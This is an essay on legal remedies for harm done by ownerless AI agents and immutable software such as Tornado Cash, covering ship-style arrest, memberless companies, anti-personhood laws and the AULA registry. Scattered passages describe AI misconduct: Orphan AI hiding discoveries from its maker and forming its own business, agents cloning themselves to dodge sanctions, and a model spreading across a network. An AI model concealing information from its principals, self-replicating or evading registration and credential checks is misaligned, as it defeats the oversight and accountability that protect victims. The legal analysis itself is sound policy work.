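The one real difference is that a fine under Koning's theory depends on North Korea's presence in the pool, so OFAC would have to show that Lazarus was using the pool around the time of the deposit. If Lazarus moved elsewhere, new depositors would no longer be helping it, and OFAC would have no grounds to fine them. A listing of the software would stay in place until OFAC removed it.

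Relayers are a more natural target, since they run a business for profit and can stop at any time. In the Pertsev case, the Dutch court found that thieves had used relayers to withdraw ether stolen in two of the hacks. But a relayer sees only a valid withdrawal request and a new address, and the mixer hides which deposit the money came from. Since the relayer can't tell which requests come from thieves, it would have to stop processing withdrawals altogether to be sure of not serving Lazarus.

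Koning's plan also depends on Tornado Cash deposits being public. Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides the sender, receiver and amount of every payment, has no public deposits to start from. One of Koning's readers pointed out that Monero users don't have to choose a special service to get privacy. Every user helps hide the others, so the theory would seem to make all of them liable or none.

Koning replied that OFAC had dealt with Monero by listing particular users and their addresses, three of them when he last checked, though he suspected this was not much use. The reader called it pointless, since a person who receives Monero can't tell whether it came from a listed address, and OFAC can't tell whether the address has paid anyone, and Koning had no answer. Fining users seems to work best against a mixer that people must visit on purpose, and a strict policy against such mixers would give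 users a reason to switch to a currency that hides every transaction.

### When the maker is missing or blameless

Even a successful prosecution leaves the program running. Pertsev's sentence may deter other developers, but it didn't close the pools. The Dutch court also confiscated his Porsche and about €1.9 million of his cryptocurrency, less than one percent of the sum he was convicted of laundering and too little to compensate the victims.

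If the maker dies, there is nobody to prosecute. Victims can sometimes claim against the estate, but the heirs may have spent the money long before an agent causes any harm. An anonymous maker is even harder to hold responsible. Nobody has established who created Bitcoin under the name Satoshi Nakamoto, and a careful developer could launch a mixer just as discreetly. If the stranger in Bruno's case launched the author's published software this way, prosecutors would be unable to find the guilty person and would know only the author, who may be innocent.

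Other makers are known but out of reach. Willkie (2025) reported that the US case against Semenov was continuing after Storm's trial, two years after prosecutors charged him. OFAC has kept him on its list, but sanctions can't make him close pools he no longer controls.

The blameless maker is the hardest case for this view, because punishing him would be wrong even if it were easy. Koning wants to protect developers who make a genuine effort to screen out dirty money, and he says lawmakers should be ashamed if they fail to do so. But a filter needs a list of stolen funds, and that list changes with every theft. The filter will soon be out of date unless somebody can update the list, and in that case the software has an operator, at least for the filter, which is the part that matters most.

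Koning likes a design called Privacy Pools, in which a user proves that her deposit belongs to a chosen set of deposits without revealing which one is hers. The set can exclude deposits from known thefts. OFAC could sanction anyone who draws up these sets carelessly and leave the rest of the system alone, so the pools themselves could remain immutable.

This works for new software whose makers want to cooperate, but not for an old program that was harmless when its maker released it and became dangerous when other people found a new use for it. The maker committed no crime and may have taken every reasonable precaution. If the program counted as AI, AB 316 would let him argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and he might deserve to win.

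The government could still pursue a mixer's depositors and relayers, whatever had happened to its maker. An agent that acts for itself may have neither. The AI that Leibo and colleagues imagined finds its own funding and outlives its owner, so there is no depositor to fine. The only party left that can act may be the company that rents it a server, which may not know that its customer has died.

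## The case for treating the software as a defendant or as claimable property

If an AI keeps paying its own server bills after its owner dies, the people it harms have nobody to sue. The law could let them sue the AI itself, much as courts have long let people sue ships. It could also find the AI a new owner, who would be responsible for it as owners are for their dogs or lorries. Both remedies adapt old law, and they work only if somebody can take control of the software or its money.

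### Duties without the vote

A company is a legal person, which is why a customer can sue it without tracking down its shareholders. Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat personhood as a bundle of duties and rights that a society assigns to solve some problem, and they argue that lawmakers can assign the parts separately. They think the question of whether an AI could also be a legal person shouldn't begin with whether it is conscious or rational, as it often does.

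The idea of giving an AI some legal rights and duties but not others draws on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how villages share land and water. She found that property rights can be separated in practice, so a farmer may have the right to use a field but not to sell it. Similarly, an AI could be subject to penalties without having the right to vote, or could make contracts without anyone deciding whether it has feelings.

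New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, after more than a century of struggle by local Māori, who regard the river as an ancestor. That status is mainly meant to ensure that people look after the river. Maritime law gives ships a legal status for a different reason, which is to let the people a ship harms collect what they are owed. Leibo and colleagues think an ownerless agent that causes harm needs a status like the ship's, and they reserve one like the river's for an AI that a family or community has come to treat as an elder.

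Either kind of person must be "addressable", meaning it has a stable name and a court knows where to find it. Companies meet this condition by registering and appointing someone to receive legal papers.

### How a court arrests a ship

If a tanker rams a pier and its owner is a shell company in a country that ignores foreign judgments, the pier's operator can bring an *action in rem*, a lawsuit against the ship rather than its owner. A court officer posts the warrant aboard and keeps the ship in port. The owner can get the ship released while the case continues by coming to court and putting up security, such as a bank guarantee. If the owner stays away, the court can sell the ship and pay the operator out of the proceeds. The buyer takes the ship free of the old claims.

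Leibo and colleagues describe this as personifying the vessel to create a defendant that courts can always sanction. That is the traditional American account. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected it in the late 1990s in the *Indian Grace* case, holding that the owners are the real defendants.

The disagreement matters because arrest usually works by putting pressure on the owner. A ship worth $40 million earns nothing at anchor, so its owner has good reason to appear and pay. Nobody will appear for an ownerless agent, so its victims would have to rely entirely on the proceeds of the sale.

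English law once went further in blaming things. If a cart or a bull killed someone, the Crown could claim it as a *deodand*, though in practice a jury valued the object and the owner paid that sum. Railways made the custom expensive. After a fatal crash at Sonning in 1841, a jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the train. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846 and in the same year let the families of people killed through someone's fault sue for damages. Deodands had gone to the Crown, so families were better off suing the railway company than having a jury set a deodand on the engine. This precedent counts against suing machines when there is a solvent company to sue instead.

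Forfeiture of guilty property has lasted longer. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), the US Supreme Court let Puerto Rico keep a yacht on which police had found marijuana, although the leasing company that owned it knew nothing about the drugs. Congress has since given innocent owners a defence in most federal cases. Forfeiture shows that a court can act against a thing without convicting anyone or calling the thing a person.

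### Arresting an agent

Suppose an AI agent sells hotel bookings. It rents a server, keeps $60,000 in various accounts, and has taken $200,000 from customers for rooms it never reserved. Its owner died two years ago, and no one can find any heirs.

The customers first have to serve court papers on something. They could notify the server company, the payment company or the agent's blockchain address. In *LCX AG v. Doe* (2022), a New York judge let a cryptocurrency exchange serve unknown hackers by sending the wallet that held the stolen money a token with a link to the court papers. An official register of agents would be more reliable, but the technical groundwork is unfinished. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed proposed Ethereum standards, including one for registering an agent's identity and reputation, and found that only 2 of the 13 written directly for AI agents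 were final.

An agent that reads its email might answer an emailed summons and try to hire a lawyer. A court would still have to decide whether a lawyer may take instructions from it and who would be bound by a settlement.

The next step is to seize the money. A payment company will obey a court order, just as a bank would. Cryptocurrency is harder to seize because the court needs the private key, which may be encrypted on the server. The customers cannot sell the server because it belongs to the company that rents it out.

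Leibo and colleagues also suggest that a court could "arrest" the agent's core software. Unlike an arrested ship, a program can run in two places at once, so arresting code has to mean ordering the host to stop running it and to preserve a copy for the court. If another copy is running elsewhere with the same keys, the arrest achieves very little. If other people already have the code, a buyer wouldn't pay much for it and would be more interested in the customer list and the web address.

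| Step | Ship | AI agent on a rented server | Immutable mixer pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve papers | An officer posts a warrant on board | Claimants notify the host, the payment company or a registered address | Claimants can message the blockchain address, but nobody reads it |
| Arrest | The officer keeps it in port | The host suspends the account, though copies may survive | Nobody can stop it |
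| Sell | The court sells the ship | The court sells the accounts, keys and any licence to operate | A buyer would gain no control, and the ether belongs to depositors |

People can't easily change their fingerprints or their relatives, but Leibo and colleagues recognise that an agent under sanctions could clone itself and obtain fresh credentials, much as the directors of a failed business start a "phoenix company" under a new name. They propose compulsory registration, so that a court could seize the agent's registered title, which represents its right to do business. They compare an agent that has lost its title to a medieval outlaw. Other firms and agents would have to refuse to deal with it or face sanctions themselves, and the companies that supply the large AI models inside most agents would check the register before serving it.

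To stop a clone from registering again, registrars could record which agent created which. They could also demand a deposit that the agent loses if it breaks the rules, or require an established party to vouch for each newcomer.

This could work for the hotel agent, which needs a payment company and probably a model supplier. But most of the enforcement would come from those companies rather than the lawsuit, and a law could require them to cut off an unregistered agent without making the agent a legal person. The scheme is also weaker against an agent that runs on a downloaded model, because no supplier sees its requests. Leibo and colleagues assume the underlying models come from a small number of identifiable developers, but a developer who has published a model for download can't later withhold it from one user.

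### A company with no members

An agent might get a name and a bank account without any new law. In 2014 Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued that existing company law could let a program act through a company that has no human members. The company would be the legal person, and the program would make the company's decisions.

Fagan describes how this might be done with a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible kind of business whose owners are called members. Someone forms an LLC, signs an operating agreement that obliges the company to do whatever the program decides, and then resigns. The LLC still holds its property and can make contracts, but no member is left to overrule the program.

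The obvious obstacle is a rule in the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute for the states, that an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But the act's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change includes court-ordered dissolution for reasons such as fraud and omits the 90-day rule, so the founder may be able to override it in the agreement before he leaves. New York's statute comes closer to permitting this openly, because it allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides.

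Fagan is still unsure whether such a company could lawfully outlast the grace period. Other business forms look less promising, because a corporation's directors must be human and a partnership is by definition an association of two or more persons.

If the device works, it gives victims a named defendant with assets held under that name, which is much of what the ship gives the pier's operator. It would also make OFAC's work easier. Because a memberless company formed abroad would still be a company, OFAC could list it as an entity, and its bank account would be property in which it plainly had an interest. Willett's objection to the listing of the Tornado Cash pools would not arise.

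The weakness is that forming the company is voluntary. A designer who wants his agent to stay out of the law's reach has no reason to give it a registered address. Bayern's device will most likely be used by people who want limited liability, which ordinarily prevents a company's creditors from pursuing its founders.

### An empty account and a convenient shield

Even if the hotel customers win, they will recover at most $60,000 of their $200,000. Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium" to deal with such shortfalls. In Roman law, the *peculium* was a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave to trade with, and it limited the owner's liability for the slave's business to the value of the fund. The law could likewise require an AI agent to hold registered capital or insurance before it does business.

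The right size for a deposit is hard to set. A deposit of $50,000 might be plenty for an agent that writes newsletters but far too little for one that trades shares. Insurance deals better with rare, large losses, but an insurer will want to know who maintains the agent, and the cover will lapse if the agent cannot pay the premiums.

The Roman example also points to the main danger, since the peculium protected the owner. If a company could launch a risky agent with a $50,000 deposit and make the agent the only defendant, it could keep years of profit and lose no more than the deposit. In Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, former federal judge Katherine Forrest says that whether liability passes from one legal person to the company that owns it depends partly on whether the parent kept up the corporate formalities and whether the conduct fell within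 the parent's expectations. The second test suits AI agents badly, because the less a company understood its agent, the more truthfully it could say that it had not expected the conduct.

A legislature could avoid much of this by making the agent liable in addition to its makers and users, never in their place. Victims would turn to the agent's assets only for what they couldn't recover from a person. That would make personhood somewhat less commercially appealing, but the dead owner's victims could still claim against the agent's assets.

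Some scholars hope that legal status would also make agents behave better. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that owning property would give an AI something to lose, and so a reason to avoid fines. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) adds that such an agent could be deterred without feeling fear, because a court could take away the money and computing power it would need to pursue its goals. The comparison with companies is of limited help because, as the article concedes, fines deter companies through people who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders.

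According to the article, much more work is also needed to learn whether legal incentives would influence an AI. The same property rights might help a dangerous agent grow rich. Legal incentives can't influence an immutable smart contract, because its code will do the same thing whatever a court threatens.

### Orphan AI and its parent

Fagan would rather give the agent an owner. He starts with agents whose origin is known and applies *accession*, the rule that a new thing belongs to whoever owns the thing it is most closely connected to. For example, a calf belongs to the cow's owner, and interest to the owner of the money that earned it.

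In his main example, a company called Parent, Inc. builds Orphan AI to search patent records for gaps between existing inventions. When it finds one, it drafts a patent for a new invention that would link the existing ones, then markets licences to their owners. Parent also gives it a general instruction to make a profit. Orphan AI finds several linking inventions that nobody has filed, does not report them to Parent, and creates a second business, Orphan, Inc., which uses them in medical diagnostic software. The software sells well, and Orphan, Inc. keeps the money.

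Today, Orphan AI probably couldn't form a corporation, since no human would be in charge. Fagan assumes that the law has changed and asks who owns the new business. He first applies the closest precedent, the rule for mixed goods, which gives the product to whoever supplied the more valuable input. Orphan AI did most of the work, but it couldn't have done any of it if Parent hadn't built it, so he gives the business to Parent.

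Fagan admits that the precedents don't require this answer. The philosopher David Hume suggested that one part of a joint product may count for more because it is more "separate and independent", which would favour Orphan. Fagan favours Parent on economic grounds, because Parent will invest less in such programs if it can't keep what they earn. He rejects splitting the profits for the same reason.

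The incentive argument is persuasive for a profitable agent and much less so for a harmful one. If Orphan, Inc. had sold faulty diagnoses, Parent would want to show that it had no connection with the business. Fagan answers that courts could hold Parent strictly liable, meaning without proof of carelessness. But that is a rule about makers' liability, and it would largely solve this problem whether or not Parent also owned the business.

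If accession applied to Tornado Cash, the founders would have a good claim to own the pools on Fagan's reasoning, because they are known to have built them. OFAC could then have argued that a foreign national had an interest in the pools, since one founder, Roman Semenov, is Russian. On Willett's reasoning, the founders can't be owners because they have neither the power nor the right to exclude anyone. Congress could still declare them owners, but they couldn't use, sell or switch off the pools.

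### Catching an agent that nobody can trace

Some agents have no traceable parent. Fagan compares one kind to a lost pet without a tag, and another to an asset its owner has hidden on purpose. For these agents he proposes *first possession*, the rule that a wild animal belongs to whoever catches it. The first person to gain decrypted access to the agent and take custody of it would become its owner.

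Fagan prefers decrypted access as the test because it is easy to verify. In the New York case *Pierson v. Post* (1805), the majority held that a hunter chasing a fox did not yet own it. Fagan is willing to consider a rule that rewards close pursuit, but there is much less to dispute when a claimant can show the court the agent's keys.

If the agent runs on a private server that only one firm uses, Fagan would give ownership to that firm, since the agent very likely came from there. He doesn't extend this to cloud companies. Amazon may host thousands of programs without attracting or controlling any particular one, and it has no more reason than anyone else to improve one that has no owner.

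Fagan also considers whether makers would build fewer agents if strangers could keep the lost ones. He imagines an agent worth 100 to its maker that costs 91 to build. A maker who expects to keep it will build it. If he thinks he has a 10 percent chance of losing it, its expected value falls to 90 and he won't. Fagan sets this worry aside because people don't plan to lose things by accident. But if professionals hunted stray agents for profit, a sensible maker would take the risk into account. He could reduce it cheaply by putting his name on the agent, so the rule might encourage people to keep their agents traceable.

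Many agents won't be worth catching. Suppose one sends fraudulent emails that cost their victims $1 million a year, breaking into it would cost $150,000, and its code would then sell for $10,000. Nobody would try to capture it unless someone offered a bounty of more than $140,000. Fagan would have governments or charities pay the bounty to whoever first captures or destroys the agent. He opposes making the government the automatic owner, because it would have no rivals and so no reason to hurry.

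A bounty on a hidden agent could reward its maker, who is best placed to capture it because he has the keys. He could release a harmful agent, wait for the government to offer a reward, and have a friend collect it. Officials could refuse to pay anyone connected with the agent's creation, but that rule would be hard to apply because the agent is on the bounty list only because nobody knows who created it.

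The law on computer intrusion would have to change as well. Fagan acknowledges that federal statute and cloud companies' contracts forbid people to break into accounts. A licence to hack ownerless agents would need a way to establish beforehand that an agent has no owner, or hunters would break into other people's property.

Fagan says much less about the agent's existing debts. Nobody would capture the hotel agent if they had to repay its customers, but if the captor could ignore those customers, they would lose their only source of compensation. Ship law offers a better answer, in which a court could sell the captured agent, pay the captor's costs and then the victims, and give the buyer title free of earlier claims. The sale would raise money to pay a judgment and give the agent an owner, so the two proposals work better together.

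Fagan doubts that legal personhood would be enough if no one owned the agent. An agent that could own property and owe taxes might create other, untraceable agents and have them secretly pass their earnings back to it. Human owners can also hide assets, but they can be imprisoned for it.

None of this helps with the Tornado Cash pools. Their code is public, so there is nothing to decrypt, and a claimant who announced that he had taken custody would gain no power over them. Even a very large bounty couldn't buy control, because no one has any to sell. But someone who gathered enough TORN votes could take over the relayer registry, and a court could order that person to change it.

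### Laws that rule out AI personhood

American legislators have mostly moved in the opposite direction from Leibo and colleagues. According to AI Frontiers, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted such laws. The early measures largely targeted environmentalists who wanted rights for rivers and animals, and included AI almost as an afterthought.

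The Utah statute forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, inanimate objects, bodies of water or atmospheric gases. The Utah Legislature (2024) defined personhood as the legal "rights and obligations" of an individual or other kind of person. It is unclear whether this would stop a court from giving an agent one narrow duty, such as paying for damage out of its own account. The statute seems less likely to block a lawsuit against the account itself, because courts have long let governments take cars and yachts without recognising them as persons. According to FastDemocracy, Tennessee's April 2026 law excludes AI, algorithms, software programs and all types of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code.

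The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes further. It would bar AI systems from owning property or managing a company, which would probably block Bayern's device in that state. It would attribute an AI's assets to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, a result close to Fagan's accession rule. It would also void any attempt to hold an AI liable. The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants courts to blame the human, "not some machine that somebody hid behind", as Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) reports.

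That is a good answer to a company that wants to blame its chatbot. For the hotel customers it would be worse than the present law, because it would expressly bar a claim against the agent and leave them to pursue the responsible human, who is dead. An exception for agents with no identifiable owner would fix this without helping owners hide, provided that an owner discovered later remained liable.

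The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of the state measures expires or provides for a scientific review. It suggests that Oklahoma, whose House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, could have required legislators to reauthorise the ban after ten years. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it interferes with the courts' powers. The case was still pending in June 2026.

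The European Union considered AI personhood and dropped it. In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea the following year, and the Commission did not take it up. By 2020 Parliament itself wanted any new liability rules to start from the position that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU has since extended its product liability law to software, so victims can sue the manufacturer if there is one.

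Pope Leo XIV (2026) made the moral case against personhood for machines in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to a gathering of AI scientists on 30 October. He said that machines are tools and that giving them rights or legal personality risks obscuring human responsibility. He warned against leaving injured people "to confront a faceless entity", in the English text reproduced in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026).

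His warning is strongest where a company would like its customers to sue an agent with an empty account, and weaker where the humans behind the agent have already gone. The hotel customers already face a faceless entity, so they would be no worse off if a court could at least order the payment company to hand over the $60,000.

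## The case for requiring an answerable party behind every agent

The hotel agent could keep taking customers' money after its owner died because the companies it dealt with never had to ask who was responsible for it. If a law required them to ask, an agent could trade only while a living person or an existing company answered for it, and courts would seldom have to decide what to do with an agent that had no owner.

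The most detailed plan of this kind is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) set out in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They compare it to the rules for companies, ships and cars. Nobody may drive a car on a public road until someone has registered it. Registration doesn't prevent crashes, but it lets the police find out whose car was involved.

AULA is partly aimed at owners who are easy to find but say they never expected what their agent did. It requires every owner to write down beforehand what the agent may do. The landlord whose agent cancelled a gas inspection would find it harder to claim surprise if his instructions had let it cancel appointments. Blycha and colleagues accept that this document doesn't settle what a reasonable person would have foreseen, since the defendant wrote it.

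The requirement is also aimed at agents whose owner has died, dissolved or gone into hiding, or was never a legal person. Its supporters argue that if an agent must be registered before it can trade, the question of who answers for it doesn't arise. That is true only if the agent needs to deal with people who check its registration.

### How a registered agent would work

The owner registers the agent with an independent registry before the agent starts work. Anyone can look up the agent and see that an identified person or company is answerable for it and that its registration is still valid. The public entry doesn't name the owner, but the registrar knows the name, discloses it when the law requires, and uses it to refuse anyone whose earlier agents have had their registration revoked.

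An agent must have at least one responsible person and may have several. Suppose two business partners build an agent together and each says the other owns it. They can't register it until at least one of them accepts responsibility, because the entry must name an identified person. This forces them to settle the matter early, while both are alive and want the agent to start earning. The registrar may not be able to tell whether the partner who signs is the true owner, but a victim mainly needs to know who answers for the agent.

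Two documents go with the entry. One works like a birth certificate and records who created and owns the agent. The other works like an employment contract and states what the agent may do, when it must ask a human and when its authority ends.

A checking program, which Blycha and colleagues call the "legal interlock", sits between the agent and the outside world. Before the agent does anything with legal consequences, the program compares the proposed act with the agent's instructions. It can allow the act, block it or refer it to the responsible person. If it lacks the information to decide, it can pass the question to the *control plane*, a service that keeps the agent's full legal record. Since these checks run outside the AI model, they don't depend on the model following its instructions.

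The agent also carries a *credential*, a signed digital statement of what it may do and until when. A hotel's computer can check the credential against a stored copy of the registry's record, without a live connection. The hotel may not yet know that the owner has cancelled the agent's authority, but it can accept the cancelled credential only until the expiry date.

The agent's instructions can also require it to contact the control plane at set intervals ("call home"). In one example, an agent that buys cinema tickets must call five times a day for instructions and may not buy any if nobody answers.

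If an agent creates other agents, each needs its own entry in the registry and can't have wider powers than its creator. If the owner revokes the first agent's authority, the others' authority ends too.

Like the register that Leibo and colleagues proposed, AULA works only if other businesses refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customer accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley said that banks have no agreed way to verify an agent or to decide who is liable when an agent goes wrong. A registry could therefore make some businesses more willing to deal with agents, because they could accept registered ones instead of refusing them all.

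### When the owner dies

Suppose the hotel agent's owner had registered it. Its instructions let it spend up to $500 on a booking and require it to call home every day. Its credential lasts 30 days, and only the owner can renew it. She renews it on 1 March and dies on 10 March.

At first nothing changes. The agent calls home on 11 March and the control plane responds as usual, because nobody has reported the owner's death. The duty to call home reveals when an agent has lost contact with the system, but not when its owner has died, unless she has to answer the call herself.

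On 14 March a customer asks for a $900 suite. The checking program refers the request to the owner, nobody replies, and the agent can't make the booking. Cheaper bookings still go through.

The credential expires on 31 March, and the checking program blocks the agent's next purchase. Even if someone has tampered with the checking program, the payment company and any hotel that follows the rules will reject the agent because its credential is out of date. The agent's program may keep running, but it can no longer do business with anyone who checks its credential.

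With registration, the agent trades without an owner for 21 days instead of two years. The registry could shorten the gap further by using official death records. Blycha and colleagues propose linking each entry to the owner's national digital identity, and they list a change in legal status among the events that can end an agent's authority. If the state reported the death on 13 March, the control plane could revoke the credential that day.

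A credential that lasted one day would also shorten the gap, but it would stop the business whenever the owner was in hospital or on a long flight. Automatic renewal would avoid that problem, but the agent could then keep running indefinitely after her death. A law that adopted this plan would have to require a human to act at each renewal and set a maximum period, because a busy owner would otherwise choose ten years.

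The registrar could tell a court who the owner was, and the customers could claim against her estate. Her executor could close the business or register the agent under a new owner. But the estate might have no money, so customers might still need the compulsory insurance or deposit that Leibo and colleagues suggested.

### Identifiers for agents

Alan Chan and colleagues propose a less strict approach in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). *Identity binding* confirms who someone is, then links that identity to an agent or to one of its actions. For example, a phone network could tag an agent's internet calls with the identity of the person who controls it, which would help the police trace a scam. A separate agent ID would hold information about a particular running agent, and certification would give some assurance about how it behaves.

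These tools help people find out who is behind an agent, but they don't by themselves stop it from acting. If the hotel agent had only an ID, the ID would keep pointing to a dead woman until somebody noticed. But a phone company could start tagging calls without waiting for hotels, banks and governments to agree on a common system. Chan and colleagues think a link to a person is useful even if that person isn't fully responsible for what the agent does.

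*AI Identity* (2026) reviewed the field in April and found no technical standard that covered every stage of handing authority to an agent. It also found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents and that the US had no federal law on AI identity. Several governments have taken small steps, most of which Blycha and colleagues describe.

| Who | What they have done | How far it goes |
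|---|---|---|
| European Union | Its AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems | It records systems and their providers, and probably leaves out most agents |
| Estonia | It is testing identity codes for AI agents | A trial |
| Singapore | It is considering whether to track agents by adapting the system behind web addresses | No decision on a national registry |
| Vietnam | A draft law would give software an electronic identity linked to its owner | The National Assembly received the draft in October 2026 |
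| US National Institute of Standards and Technology | It has begun work on identity and authorisation for agents | Early work on standards |
| Palo Alto Networks, a security company | It sells a product that lists a customer's agents and gives them credentials for a single task | The customer writes the rules for its own agents |

No government or company uses the full AULA system, and Blycha and colleagues' claim that it would reduce harm is still a prediction. They are testing a version in supercomputer simulations, comparing the harm agents do with and without it, but haven't published the results.

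### Agents that refuse to break the law

People can use a registry to find out who answers for an agent, but it would be even better if the agent didn't cheat its customers. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose founder hands the work to several AI agents and stops supervising them. One collects data from websites and may break their terms of service. Another borrows ideas from patents, and a third writes forecasts for investors that may be fraudulent.

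None of these agents is a legal person, and it may be hard to hold the founder liable for what they do. Kolt points out that the agents' conduct will still either comply with the law or break it, and in that practical sense he calls them "subjects of law". Lawmakers in California and New York have begun to write this way too. Their laws on advanced AI refer to conduct by a model that would be a crime, such as assault, extortion or theft, if a human did it.

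In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that makers design agents to obey a broad set of legal requirements and refuse to do anything illegal, even for the person they work for. Blycha and colleagues summarise the proposal.

A hotel agent designed to follow the law would refuse to take money for rooms it hadn't reserved, even if its owner had died and nobody checked its credential. But its customers could still lose money through an honest mistake, and there would be nobody to pay them back.

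The design also depends on a builder who wants a law-abiding agent and knows how to make one. The assassin in Koning's thought experiment would not want a robot that refused to kill. An agent that works across borders must also decide which country's law to follow when the laws conflict. Kolt adds that humans didn't write existing law with such agents in mind, and that capable agents may come to influence the rules meant to restrain them.

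AI companies already do something similar. Anthropic has published a constitution for its models, and OpenAI researchers have taught models to recall and reason about written rules before answering. But the companies write these rules themselves, and the rules cover far less than the law does. No government appears to require that AI systems be designed to follow the law.

Blycha and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, because a law-following agent would give the checking program fewer acts to block. I agree, mainly because the approaches fail in different circumstances. An outside check may still stop an agent that was badly trained, and good training may keep an agent behaving properly where nobody checks.

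### Agents outside the system

An owner could avoid registration by running an agent in a country that doesn't require it. Blycha and colleagues concede that AULA can't stop someone from copying a downloadable model onto private hardware. They cite an Anthropic experiment in which an openly available model spread to every machine on an eight-machine network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into, so the result is weak evidence about well-defended networks. But it suggests that an agent could copy itself without anyone registering the copies.

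They reply that an unregistered agent still needs computing power, money and data, and that it has fewer places to get them as more businesses check registration. These checks work well against an agent that buys what it needs, but much less well against one that steals computing power or trades only with people who don't care whether it is registered.

They also propose chips that would hold a machine's credential and could stop the machine when its authority ended. That could help with a delivery robot whose manufacturer went bankrupt, but not with a robot built by an assassin, who would leave out the chip.

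Another weakness is that owners could register their agents in countries with light rules, as shipowners often do with their ships. A careless registry might accept anyone who paid the fee.

AULA partly answers this. A business can verify an entry only if it has the registry's public key, a code for checking digital signatures, from a source it trusts. A government could publish a list of approved registries and leave the careless ones off. It could easily exclude a small country that sold registrations to criminals, but excluding a major trading partner would be much harder because that country's honest businesses would suffer too.

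### Harmless software and anonymous speech

Blycha and colleagues define an AI agent very broadly and would require registration for every agent involved in "consequential" activity. Fagan's newsletter program might qualify if it used AI, since it takes subscribers' money. If it did, its owner would have to register it and keep renewing its credential, even though the program is unlikely to do much harm.

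The law could reduce the burden by requiring less of harmless agents. Blycha and colleagues describe a proposal by Kevin Werbach that would give every registered agent a number but require a bond only at the highest level of registration. The newsletter might need only the number, while an agent that traded shares would need the bond. A program that sorted its owner's holiday photos would not need to register.

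Anonymous speech is a harder problem. Blycha and colleagues keep the owner's name out of the public entry, and Chan and colleagues stress that linking an identity to an agent needn't make it public. Keeping the name private would protect a writer from angry readers, but not from a hostile government that can order the registrar to reveal it. A dissident who used an agent to publish banned articles would be taking a serious risk by registering it.

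The law could exempt agents that only publish and require registration for those that spend money, make contracts or enter other people's accounts. A real drawback is that the exemption would also cover agents that spread propaganda. The exemption would not help someone like Tyler Almeida, one of the Texas plaintiffs, if he used an agent to make a private donation. He would have to trust the registrar or send the money himself.

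The power to revoke credentials could also be abused. A government that controlled the system could shut down a critic's business by cancelling its agents' authority. Blycha and colleagues want the operators of the control plane to owe duties of confidentiality and accurate record-keeping to a court or regulator, but they acknowledge that the rules for these operators are not yet settled.

### A front for the real owner

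A criminal could pay a student $200 to register an agent in the student's name. The registry would then have an identified person on file, but not the one who gave the orders or kept the profits.

Better identity checks would solve only part of this. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a working prototype that ties an agent's code to its operator through biometrics such as fingerprints, and detects whether someone has swapped the code. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes another way to cryptographically bind an agent to a person's existing identity. These methods make it harder to register an agent in a stranger's name or to replace a harmless program with a dangerous one. But they wouldn't reveal whether the student is acting for someone else, because he is the person who registered the agent.

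Even so, a front is more useful to the police than nobody. They can question the student about who paid him, and a court can order him to revoke the agent's credential, which he has the power to do. The registrar can then refuse to register more agents for him, so the criminal has to find a new front each time, although that may not be expensive.

The victims are worse off, because a student who needed $200 probably can't compensate them. A bond would help, as would making whoever controls or profits from the agent liable alongside the person who registered it. Company law has a similar problem with directors who lend their names to businesses they don't run. AULA could have that same problem, since the responsible person may itself be a company.

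### Software already in use

Registration works best when it happens before the agent starts running. Blycha and colleagues point out that an agent registered later has no record of who authorised its earlier acts, and that copies it made in the meantime may be impossible to trace. The longer a government waits to require registration, the more such agents there will be.

Anyone willing to take responsibility for an existing agent can still register it. If a newsletter's owner is still alive, for example, the owner could register it in an afternoon. If nobody comes forward, businesses can treat the agent as unregistered and refuse to deal with it. The rule can also cover new agents built on models that people have already downloaded, because each new agent must present a credential to trade.

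This doesn't work for the Tornado Cash pools. They aren't AI agents under AULA's definition, and nobody can add a checking program to them or make them contact a home server. They also don't need a credential, because they don't buy anything or request services.

A registry could at most restrict the agents that use the pools. An owner could forbid a registered agent to send money to the pools, and the checking program would block the payment. A person with an ordinary wallet could still make the same deposit.

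## Whether the human assassin and the immutable robot are alike

J.P. Koning's thought experiment in Moneyness starts with a Russian assassin who regularly poisons people, some of them American, for criticising Putin. OFAC can sanction him, which bars Americans from dealing with him and denies him the use of any bank account, car or company shares that the sanctions reach. Koning admits that this might not stop the assassin but says it would make his job harder.

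The assassin then builds an artificial intelligence, teaches it everything he knows about killing, gives it a body and throws away the keys, so that nobody can change it. The robot kills with the same techniques he used. On Koning's reading of the Tornado Cash ruling, OFAC can defend Americans from the assassin but not from the robot. Koning calls this an "incongruity" and asks whether there is a reason to leave it in place.

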